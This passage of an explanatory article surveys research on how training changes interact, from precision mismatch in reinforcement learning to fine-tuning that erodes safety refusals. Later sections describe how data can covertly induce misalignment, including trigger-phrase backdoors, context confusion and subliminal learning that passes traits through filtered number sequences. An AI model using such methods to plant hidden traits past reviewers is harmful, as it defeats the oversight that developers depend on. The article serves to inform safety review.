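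Users would rarely notice the difference. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on one sentence from the model Qwen3-8B. They agree closely on most of it, but after "The problem states", the inference engine's most likely next token is "that", while the training software's is a colon and a line break. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny difference can send a token to different experts.

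Reinforcement learning uses the probabilities as well as the text. Its formula for updating the model assumes that the answers came from the training software's own probabilities. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the training software assigns to an answer $y$, and $\mu(y)$ for the inference engine's probability. The importance ratio compares them:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

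If $\rho$ is 0.5, the inference engine produces the answer twice as often as the formula assumes, so the answer has twice the influence it should. Multiplying its contribution by $\rho$ corrects this.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its $T$ tokens, so small differences can compound, for example if the two programs differ by 0.1% on every token.

| Answer length (tokens) | Ratio if training is always 0.1% lower | Typical distance from 1 if the direction is random |
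|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 3% |
| 8,000 | 0.0003 | 9% |

Real differences are less regular than in either column, and a few tokens differ far more than the rest.

### Corrections and number formats

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem in the post *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. "Off-policy" means learning from answers generated by a different policy, or set of answer probabilities. With a 32-billion-parameter model, they found tokens to which the inference engine assigned a probability of 1 and the training software a probability of 0.

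Their fix, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by that token's ratio, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, a token with a probability of 0.20 in training and 0.16 in inference counts 1.25 times. A token with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01 counts twice instead of 20 times. The cap keeps a few rare tokens from dominating an update, but it leaves some of the bias. Several reinforcement learning libraries adopted the fix within weeks. The workshop version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that it stabilizes training even when aggressive quantization stores the inference engine's numbers in very few bits.

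Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that BF16 itself is the root cause. The older FP16 format also has 16 bits but uses three more for precision and three fewer for range, which makes its steps eight times finer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on two ordinary math tests in BF16, FP16 and the much finer FP32.

| Format | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
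|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62.4% | 29.9% |
| FP16 | 63.1% | 30.9% |
| FP32 | 62.4% | 28.4% |

The number format had a large effect on training. Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 problems that the model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. In BF16, the popular algorithm GRPO peaked at 73% in one codebase and 84% in another before it collapsed. The correction from Yao and colleagues raised these peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. A stricter correction, which uses the ratio for the whole answer and discards answers whose ratio is too high, was stable but slow and reached 95%. Switching both programs to FP16 gave 99%, even with a very simple algorithm.

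The stricter correction added up to 22 points in BF16 but almost none once both programs used FP16, which is a large cancelling interaction. As with ScaleRL's precision fix, a leave-one-out test could make the correction look useless.

### Replies from 2026

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that the number format is the root cause. Their FP16 run on a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed much like the BF16 run. Lowering the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the mismatch small, which suggests that it isn't just fixed rounding noise. They also prove that the gradient error can grow at most with the square of the answer length. In their runs, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which raises that limit at least ninefold. Training of the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed about 200 steps later. Halving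 the learning rate at intervals set by the timing of this surge prevented the collapse.

The zero-mismatch study gives more direct evidence that the mismatch does harm. It introduced an inference engine whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with vLLM, but reached 0.753 with the exact engine. So the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself, although results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learning rate affects whether it does. In another experiment from the zero-mismatch study, a standard measure of how far the model had moved stayed near normal for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

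Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) tested the dependence on settings by rewarding a small model for shorter answers, a deliberately easy task that any working algorithm should learn quickly. The table shows most of the settings tested.

| Trainer stores weights in | Trainer computes in | Inference engine | Learning rate | Learns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
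| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |

In the second row, more precise arithmetic in the trainer stopped the model from learning. Hugging Face blames clipping, a safeguard that stops the algorithm from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved past a set limit in the desired direction. Suppose the limit is 20%, and a token in a well-rewarded answer has a probability of 0.30 in the trainer and 0.24 in the inference engine. The trainer's probability is 25% higher before any learning, so the algorithm ignores a token it should learn from. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a similar problem in a much larger model, GLM-5.2. In a run by the company Fireworks, clipping discarded about 45% of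 tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with exactly matched software clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

Hugging Face concludes that training fails when the two programs compute in different precisions and the learning rate is too low to overcome the difference. This doesn't explain the fifth row, where everything is in BF16. A likelier cause in that row is that the trainer also stores the weights in BF16, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1.

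A higher learning rate rescued training in these experiments, but Zhang and colleagues rescued training with a lower one. The tasks and run lengths were very different, so the results don't contradict each other. But an engineer can't use either result alone to choose a safe learning rate for a new inference engine.

The right correction also depends on what causes the mismatch. Besides rounding, one possible cause is outdated parameters in the inference engine, which can occur in streaming setups like ScaleRL's. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) tested both problems, separately and together, on a 600-million-parameter model. The table shows the model's accuracy on number puzzles after 40 training steps. Accuracy started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when the model was trained with neither problem.

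| Correction | Low-precision engine | Outdated parameters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Importance sampling and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Score centering subtracts a systematic drift that the mismatch adds to each update. When tested with only the low-precision engine, it appeared to solve the problem completely, but with outdated parameters the model barely improved on its starting accuracy. The losses from the two problems also aren't additive. With importance sampling, the separate losses were 3.3 and 25.6 points, which sum to 28.9, but the actual combined loss was 19.4. The test had only 64 puzzles, so smaller differences in the table may be noise.

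### SmolLM3: a fault that the ablations shared

The effect of a simpler mistake can also depend on a second setting. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a mistake in the pretraining of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The model was too big for one GPU, so the team used tensor parallelism to split each layer's weights across two. Each GPU generated random starting values for its half, but the code gave both GPUs the same random seed. The two halves therefore started out correlated, which made the model learn less efficiently.

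The team had run extensive ablations at the full model size, each on 100 billion tokens, without noticing anything wrong. These ablations also used tensor parallelism, so the fault presumably affected both the baseline and the modified versions. Comparing them could show which version was better, but not that all were worse than they should have been.

The team noticed the problem about 1 trillion tokens into a planned run of 11 trillion. The loss was still falling smoothly, but SmolLM3 scored worse than its predecessor SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters. The team had already tested the changes to the architecture and data, so they suspected tensor parallelism, which SmolLM2 hadn't needed. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using SmolLM3's recipe, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The run with tensor parallelism had a higher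 loss and lower scores, and by comparing the weights they traced the fault to the seed.

They found and fixed the fault within a day, but had to restart the run and discard about two days of work on 384 GPUs, or some 18,000 GPU-hours. Continuing would probably have given them a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

The fix adds each GPU's position in its group, 0 or 1, to the seed. Without tensor parallelism, the model isn't split and the position is always 0, so the old and new code do the same thing. The fix therefore has no effect on its own, and its entire benefit comes from its interaction with tensor parallelism.

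Earlier in the same project, a fix meant only to restore speed also affected training. The data loader built an index that grew with the number of steps, which slowed the full run but hadn't slowed the much shorter ablations. The team switched to an older loader, which restored the speed but made the loss noisier. The older loader read each document's sequences in order, so a single long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. The team had to shuffle the sequences before relaunching.

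### A leak at one model width

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* reports a fault that depended on the model's size. During development, a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) let the model use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict. This happened only when the values for one token took up a particular number of bytes, which depends on the model's width, and tests at smaller widths had missed it.

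The leak made the loss very low. To expose it, the study ran the kernel at the model's actual width, changed later tokens, and checked whether this affected earlier positions. It excluded the faulty runs from its results. If the leak had affected only one of the two models in a comparison, engineers could have credited the lower loss to whatever change they were testing.

In the cases of the mismatch, the seed and the kernel, the code worked in the setting where engineers tested it but failed when they changed another setting, such as the learning rate, the number of GPUs per model or the width. Each of those settings was reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who approved the code and the setting separately could have missed the problem.

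A common way to check a code change is to run the same trained model through the old and new versions and compare the answers. For a new inference engine, this shows whether users will get similar answers from the current model, but not what the next model will learn from the engine's output. The experiments here measured rewards, test scores and loss, so they don't establish that such faults make models less safe. But SmolLM3 kept improving despite its fault, and the team noticed the fault only because they had an older model's scores for comparison. A similar fault that made a model slightly more sycophantic could easily go unnoticed if nobody had measured sycophancy in a comparable model.

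## When do harmless data changes shift behavior in combination?

Small data changes on unrelated subjects mostly seem not to alter each other's effects. Researchers have found much larger combined effects when two sets of examples teach a model how to answer similar questions, and when the same data is used with different training settings or a different starting model.

### Ten data experiments in one training run

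The best evidence for independence comes from *Train Once, Answer All*, in which Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) saved money by running ten data experiments at once while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Together the experiments altered 3.7 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, or 1.8%. One added documents about invented facts, such as the achievements of a Martian government, another added math puzzles, and a third taught the model to repeat a user's prompt whenever it contained a trigger phrase. The run took 15 days on eight GPUs, so ten separate runs would have taken 150 days on the same hardware.

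Experiments that share a training run produce correct results only if they don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution regardless of which others are present. For example, the math puzzles should lead to the same math accuracy with or without the invented facts.

They tested this on a partly trained model, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. They continued its training for 100 steps, with data from one experiment replacing about 1% of the text, and then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. After repeating this for each experiment, they did one more run with all the data together. The results form what they call a dependence matrix. The table shows an invented example for two exams, where each experiment consists of training on one exam's answers.

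| Training data | Change in score on exam A | Change in score on exam B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to exam A | +10 | +6 |
| Answers to exam B | +6 | +10 |
| Both | +16 | +16 |

Each set of answers also helps with the other exam, so these experiments aren't independent. But they don't interact, because each number in the bottom row is the sum of the two above it.

In the real matrix, no experiment had a significant effect on another's outcome. The math puzzles raised accuracy on easy math problems by 45.4 points, while the other data barely affected it. Training on everything together gave about the same outcomes as training on each experiment's data alone, so this comparison showed no interactions. Tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters found no dependence either.

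The full training run is consistent with this. Its final loss on unseen text was 2.6100, versus 2.6088 for an otherwise identical model without the experiments. It also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had each used separate runs. These replications are reassuring, but a finding can be reproduced in a shared run even if the size of the effect changes.

The test did detect dependence where Bordt and Pawelczyk expected it, when they repeated it on ten standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and they suspect that the benchmarks contain similar questions. Such a spillover from one dataset to another's outcome, as in the invented exams, doesn't by itself show an interaction. Training on all ten benchmarks together raised scores by more, on average, than training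 on each benchmark's answers alone, but additive spillovers would also produce that result.

The test also has limits. To estimate the noise, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the model for 2,000 steps without any experiment and recorded how much each score varied. Math accuracy in the larger models fluctuated by about 1 point, so the test would miss twenty changes that each shifted accuracy by 0.2 points. It also can't reproduce changes that take effect over a whole training run. They had to leave out one of the ten experiments because it depended on the model never having seen certain texts.

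They warn that experiments may interfere with each other if they target similar behavior or alter a large part of the data. In one of their tests, replacing 5% of the text slightly worsened the model's general predictions. Both warnings apply strongly to post-training, where most changes affect how a model answers users and a new fine-tuning set can make up a large share of the examples. The lack of interactions among puzzles, invented facts and trigger phrases is therefore weak evidence that, say, new customer service dialogues and new medical dialogues would not interact.

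### The same data with different settings

Fine-tuning on ordinary, helpful examples can make a model more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 general instructions and answers, after removing the examples related to safety. At the recommended settings, the share of 330 harmful requests that the model fully carried out rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

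That surprising effect came from a single change, so it isn't evidence of an interaction. But Qi and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with other learning rates and batch sizes, so the experiments form a small factorial design.

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

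The recommended settings are the lower learning rate and a batch size of 128. Reducing the batch size to 16 increases the harmful rate by 7.5 percentage points, and raising the learning rate increases it by 18.1. If these effects were additive, the rate with both changes would be 41.7%. The actual rate was 46.4%, an interaction of 4.7 percentage points. In log-odds, the interaction is about 0.03, practically zero.

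Even the 4.7-point interaction could easily be noise. With 330 requests per model, its standard error is about 4.9 points if the sampling errors are independent, and the table gives only one result for each combination. The estimate also depends heavily on which batch sizes we compare. It changes to −0.8 points if we use 32 instead of 16, and to 7.1 if we use 64 instead of 128. The two effects therefore look additive, though their combined effect is still serious.

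The same numbers do show a large interaction between the data and the settings. Without fine-tuning, the learning rate and batch size have no effect, and the harmful rate stays at 0.3%. With fine-tuning on Alpaca, moving from the recommended settings to the most damaging ones in the table raises the rate by 30.3 points. Some interaction is inevitable, since a training stage's settings can't matter if the stage never runs. As a result, a reviewer who approves a dataset after testing it at one learning rate has learned little about its effect at another.

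*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor optimization choices cause much of this damage. The researchers fine-tuned the same Llama model on Alpaca and on Dolly, a smaller set of general instructions, and searched for better settings, including the learning rate and batch size. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply.

| Fine-tuning data | Original settings | Best settings found | Change |
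|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | −11.34 points |
| Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | −10.38 points |

Better settings lowered the unsafe rate by about the same amount with both datasets, so the interaction between settings and dataset is only about 1 point. It would probably be larger with ORCA, another set of instructions and answers. With 15,000 ORCA examples, the unsafe rate was already zero at ordinary settings and couldn't go lower, so switching from Dolly to ORCA would remove the entire 11-point benefit of better settings. Kim and colleagues don't know why ORCA was so harmless. It resembled a safety dataset slightly more than the others did, but they consider the similarity too low to be the whole explanation.

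Kim and colleagues mostly varied one setting at a time, so their search can't show how all the settings combine. They did find that the effect of longer training depended on the learning rate. At the lower rate, training for more epochs (passes through the data) reduced the share of unsafe replies from 15.56% to 8.56%. At the higher rate, the share stayed high however long training lasted. Qi and colleagues had concluded that the number of epochs had little effect on safety, and Kim and colleagues say this holds when the learning rate is high.

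The improvement may also be narrower than it appears from the headline figures. The main measure crudely counts a reply as unsafe if it lacks phrases such as "I cannot". On a harder set of disguised requests, the best settings only reduced unsafe replies from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model's score on harmless requests in a similar style also fell, from 80.5 to 74.8.

### Why small shifts could add up to a large one

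Kim and colleagues explain their results with a "safety basin", a region around the original parameters where the model still refuses harmful requests. Small batches and high learning rates can push the parameters out of this region. When they added random noise to the parameters in one test, the model lost its safety training well before it lost much of its general ability. Models whose parameters had moved further during fine-tuning also tended to give more unsafe replies.

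If this picture is right, two harmless data changes could be harmful together. Suppose the basin extends 5 units from the original parameters in every direction, and each of two datasets moves the parameters by 3 units. Either dataset alone leaves the model inside the basin. If the two push in the same direction, together they move the model 6 units, which takes it outside. If they push at right angles, the total distance is $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ units and the model stays inside. If they push in opposite directions, they cancel out.

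This would also explain why unrelated experiments like those of Bordt and Pawelczyk don't interfere with each other while similar ones might. But the example is much simpler than a real model. A real model's basin needn't be round, and training on the second dataset would start from parameters that the first had already moved. Kim and colleagues didn't test two datasets together.

Their own remedy keeps the parameters close to their original values. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly averaged the new parameters with a running average that began at the original model. This reduced unsafe replies to 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca without any extra safety data. The method is itself a training change whose benefit depends on the data, because it can only help when the data makes the model less safe.

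### Good advice in the wrong context

An appropriate training example can still teach a model something harmful. Scientists should usually keep their research data so that others can check the results, but a phone app that keeps its users' personal data indefinitely may violate their privacy. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found that fine-tuning a model on advice to keep research data makes it more likely to recommend keeping app users' personal data indefinitely.

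Researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate. An AI judge then rated the models' answers to questions about sensitive personal data. The share of answers rated misaligned rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning to 11.9–31.2% afterward. In a similar test on gender, the training examples were about selecting animals for breeding and the test questions were about people. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

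General safety tests would probably miss this. On a benchmark designed to detect broad misalignment, the models trained on the research examples gave bad answers at most 0.8% of the time. Filtering the data wouldn't help either, because the same kind of AI judge had already removed the few training examples it rated as misaligned.

So far this is another surprising effect of one data change. Bakman and colleagues found evidence for an interaction when they added other data to the research examples. Adding 500 to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help, even when they outnumbered the research examples four to one. But adding just 50 examples of good advice about personal data brought the misalignment rate back to about its original level. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the largest increase.

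| Fine-tuning data | Without privacy examples | With 50 privacy examples |
|---|---|---|
| No research examples | 2.4% | Not measured |
| 1,000 research examples | 31.2% | About 2.4% |

One of the four rates is missing, but we can still put a bound on the interaction. If $Y_{01}$ is the missing rate, then

$$I = 2.4 - 31.2 - Y_{01} + 2.4 = -26.4 - Y_{01}$$

The privacy examples lower the misalignment rate by about 29 points when the research examples are present. Without the research examples, they can lower it by at most 2.4 points, because a rate can't be negative. The interaction is therefore at least 26 points in size.

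Suppose a developer's current pipeline already includes the 50 privacy examples. One engineer proposes removing them because they seem to do nothing, and another proposes adding the research examples. Adding the research examples alone leaves the rate at about 2.4%, and so does removing the privacy examples alone, if the first engineer is right. Each change would pass the 7% limit used earlier, but together they raise the rate to 31.2%. Among the experiments in this section, this comes closest to harmless changes shifting behavior in combination, but it relies on the rate after removing only the privacy examples, the one rate Bakman and colleagues didn't measure.

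The effect on other subjects was usually small, but not always. Training Llama-3.2-3B on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, raised its privacy misalignment from 2.4% to 13.0%. If that effect and the effect of the research examples were additive, training on both would raise it to about 42%. Some spillovers reduced misalignment. The research examples lowered Llama-3-8B's misalignment on physical safety questions, which was fairly high to begin with, from 20.9% to 10.4%. Bakman and colleagues didn't train any model on two of these datasets together, so it is unknown whether such effects add up.

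The main effect is as large as it is partly because the privacy questions were written to resemble the training questions. Rewording them reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it. The effect also appeared with real data. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from Dolly that involve choosing among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Fine-tuning on these made models more willing to choose among job applicants by age, disability or religion than fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly examples did.

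### Why the advice carries over

A language model turns each question into lists of numbers, called representations. Bakman and colleagues found that questions about research data and questions about personal data have very similar representations before any fine-tuning. They propose that, because of this similarity, training on one kind changes how the model handles the other.

A simplified layer shows the idea. Suppose it multiplies a representation $h$ by a table of weights $W$. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the output moves by

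$$h(W + \Delta W) - hW = h\,\Delta W$$

Training shifts the model's answers to two questions with nearly the same $h$ in nearly the same way, even if only one of them appears in the training data. If the shift makes the model recommend keeping research data, it can also make it recommend keeping personal data. The 50 privacy examples presumably work because they train the model to treat the two kinds of question differently. General safety examples mostly involve quite different questions, so they don't train it to make this distinction.

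Bakman and colleagues checked this by applying the average movement of the training questions to the privacy questions in the original model. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than applying a random movement. They also made the training questions' representations less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning, and misalignment fell substantially in most cases. However, the models also learned the training examples less well with this second intervention, which may explain part of the improvement. Their average loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with a fall to 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning.

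In the simplified layer, the movements from two datasets add up, since $h(\Delta W_A + \Delta W_B) = h\,\Delta W_A + h\,\Delta W_B$. The rate of bad answers can still jump, because a model may keep giving the same answer until the total movement is large enough to change it. This resembles the mixture of chemicals described earlier, whose doses added up even though their separate effects were undetectable. It also suggests that a reviewer choosing which data changes to test together could start with datasets whose questions have similar representations, even if a person would file them under different subjects.

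### Data that affects only related models

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A "student" model fine-tuned on the filtered numbers still develops a preference for owls. Subliminal learning can also transmit misalignment.

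Cloud and colleagues found that it worked mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model. A simplified argument shows why that matters. Suppose both start from the parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training has moved it by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ describes how the model's outputs change as its parameters change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. When the student takes a small step to imitate those outputs, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

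$$\Delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever inputs the student trains on. Training the student to write the teacher's numbers can therefore also move it toward the teacher's preference for owls. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the argument no longer rules out a negative overlap.

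Transfer can occur without a shared starting model, despite what this suggested, but it is usually far weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models with 160 million parameters, some of which shared their random initial parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. For each group, the table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student trained on neutral numbers, and how much those students' probability of naming the animal increased.

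| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial parameters only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

This factorial experiment shows a strong interaction. Sharing the initial parameters adds 5.2 points to the median gain if the data order differs and 33.4 points if it is the same, so the interaction is 28.2 points. Multiplying the separate effects would predict a gain of only about 14 points with both, so the two also reinforce each other on a multiplicative scale. The medians exclude unsuccessful students, which were much more common in the last three groups, so including them would probably widen the gap.

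The more important interaction for a reviewer is between the data and the starting model. The teacher's numbers have a large effect on a student built on the same model as the teacher, and usually very little on an unrelated one. Suppose a developer adds the numbers to a pipeline built on an unrelated model, and testers find no change. Another team tests the pipeline without the numbers, replacing its model with the one the teacher came from, and also finds no problem. The pipeline with both changes could acquire the teacher's trait, even though each change passed its own test. An unrelated model isn't completely safe, since the largest gain among students that shared neither property was 61.1 points.

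These experiments used harmless preferences and very small models, and the exact numbers may not carry over. The contrast was weaker with OLMo models. The median gain was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points when they differed in initial parameters, pretraining text or both.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training settings. Blank and colleagues attribute it to the student learning a "steering vector", a fixed shift in the model's internal representations that produces the trait. In their experiments, the student learned this shift with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. They also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning with plain gradient descent while training all the weights,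 but needed a much higher learning rate than with Adam. The apparent interaction between the data and the optimizer may therefore have been partly an interaction with the learning rate, as in the comparisons of new optimizers at old settings.

The amount of data needed also seems to depend on the method. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. But Tang and colleagues tried a method in which the student writes the training text itself and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. With this method, a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. An engineer who switches to it could therefore pass on a trait with far fewer texts than ordinary fine-tuning usually needs.

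Reading the data is unlikely to reveal the problem. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In the 160-million-parameter models, the random numbers still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. Much of the signal was therefore in the frequencies, which no human reviewer would find suspicious.

Testing the student for the teacher's trait helps but may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colors, and found that students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favorite. Often one of these similar things gained more than the favorite itself. If harmful traits spread the same way, a reviewer who knows exactly what is wrong with a teacher would still need to test its students for related faults.

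## Does an early change alter what later training does?

An early change to training can alter or reverse the effect of a later stage. In several experiments, a change that improved the model before post-training made it worse afterward, or vice versa. Each stage starts from the previous stage's parameters, and in reinforcement learning the model also generates the answers it is trained on.

### Why the starting point matters

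Suppose a model takes one step of plain gradient descent on dataset A and then one on dataset B. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two gradients at the starting parameters $\theta$, $\eta$ for the learning rate, and $H_B$ for the curvature of B's loss, which describes how its gradient changes as the parameters move. After the first step, B's gradient is about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$, so the model ends up at

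$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

The two middle terms are the shifts that each dataset would cause alone, and the last term is their interaction. If B comes first, that term becomes $\eta^2 H_A g_B$, so the order of training usually matters. The difference is tiny for one pair of steps, but a training stage has thousands of steps and can move the model to a region where the gradients are very different.

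Reinforcement learning depends on the starting point more directly, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified task in which the model must make $T$ correct decisions in a row to get a reward. If each decision is right with probability $P$, the model succeeds in a fraction $P^T$ of its attempts. With six decisions, increasing $P$ from 50% to 90% raises the success rate from 1.6% to 53%, giving reinforcement learning 34 times as many successes to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning shortened the slow initial phase of reinforcement learning both in this simplified setting and in a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model on school math.

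### Toxic data that makes detoxification easier

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering still helps after later steps to reduce toxicity. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained two models with different seeds at each percentage.

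The table compares the models without forum posts to those with 10%, using average toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Step after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data | Effect of the toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful replies | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | −17.2 |
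| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |

The forum posts made the untreated model more toxic, but every later step reversed their effect, an example of the sign reversal described earlier. With steering, toxicity was lowest when the posts made up 10% of the training data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered model trained without the posts.

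Steering shifts the model's internal representations away from a "toxicity" direction while it generates text. It doesn't change the parameters, so it isn't a form of training, and the last two rows are better evidence that training stages interact. The reversal under supervised fine-tuning is small enough to be noise, but the one under direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, is much larger, with an interaction of $-11.4 - 8.1 = -19.5$ points.

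Strong steering also does more damage to the model trained on forum posts, raising its loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23. The clean model's loss rises from 2.60 to 2.88. With weak steering, which gives a fairer comparison, the model trained on forum posts has a toxicity of 16.3 and a loss of 2.65, both lower than the strongly steered clean model's. On a second set of prompts, though, the strongly steered clean model is less toxic (13.3 versus 20.1).

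Li and colleagues explain the reversal with "entanglement". A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with a direction the model uses for medical vocabulary. Moving the model 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units along the medical direction, which could damage its answers about medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

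The evidence from the actual language models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the models' internal activity. Classifiers for the model trained with 25% forum posts were only about 1 percentage point more accurate on average, but more of them were highly accurate. This matters for steering, which acts on the 30 parts of the model where detection works best. The result fits the entanglement account but doesn't show that entanglement explains the benefit from direct preference optimization.

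Removing the 4chan posts lowers the base model's toxicity by 8.1 points, so a reviewer who tested the filter on that model would approve it. But if the developer then used direct preference optimization, the final model would be 11.4 points more toxic with the filter than without it. These models are small, and 4chan is an extreme source, so the best share of 4chan data for a larger model could be very different.

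### Longer pretraining that makes fine-tuning worse

More pretraining can also improve a base model but make the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on an instruction-following test, and 2% lower on a science test. It performed only about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

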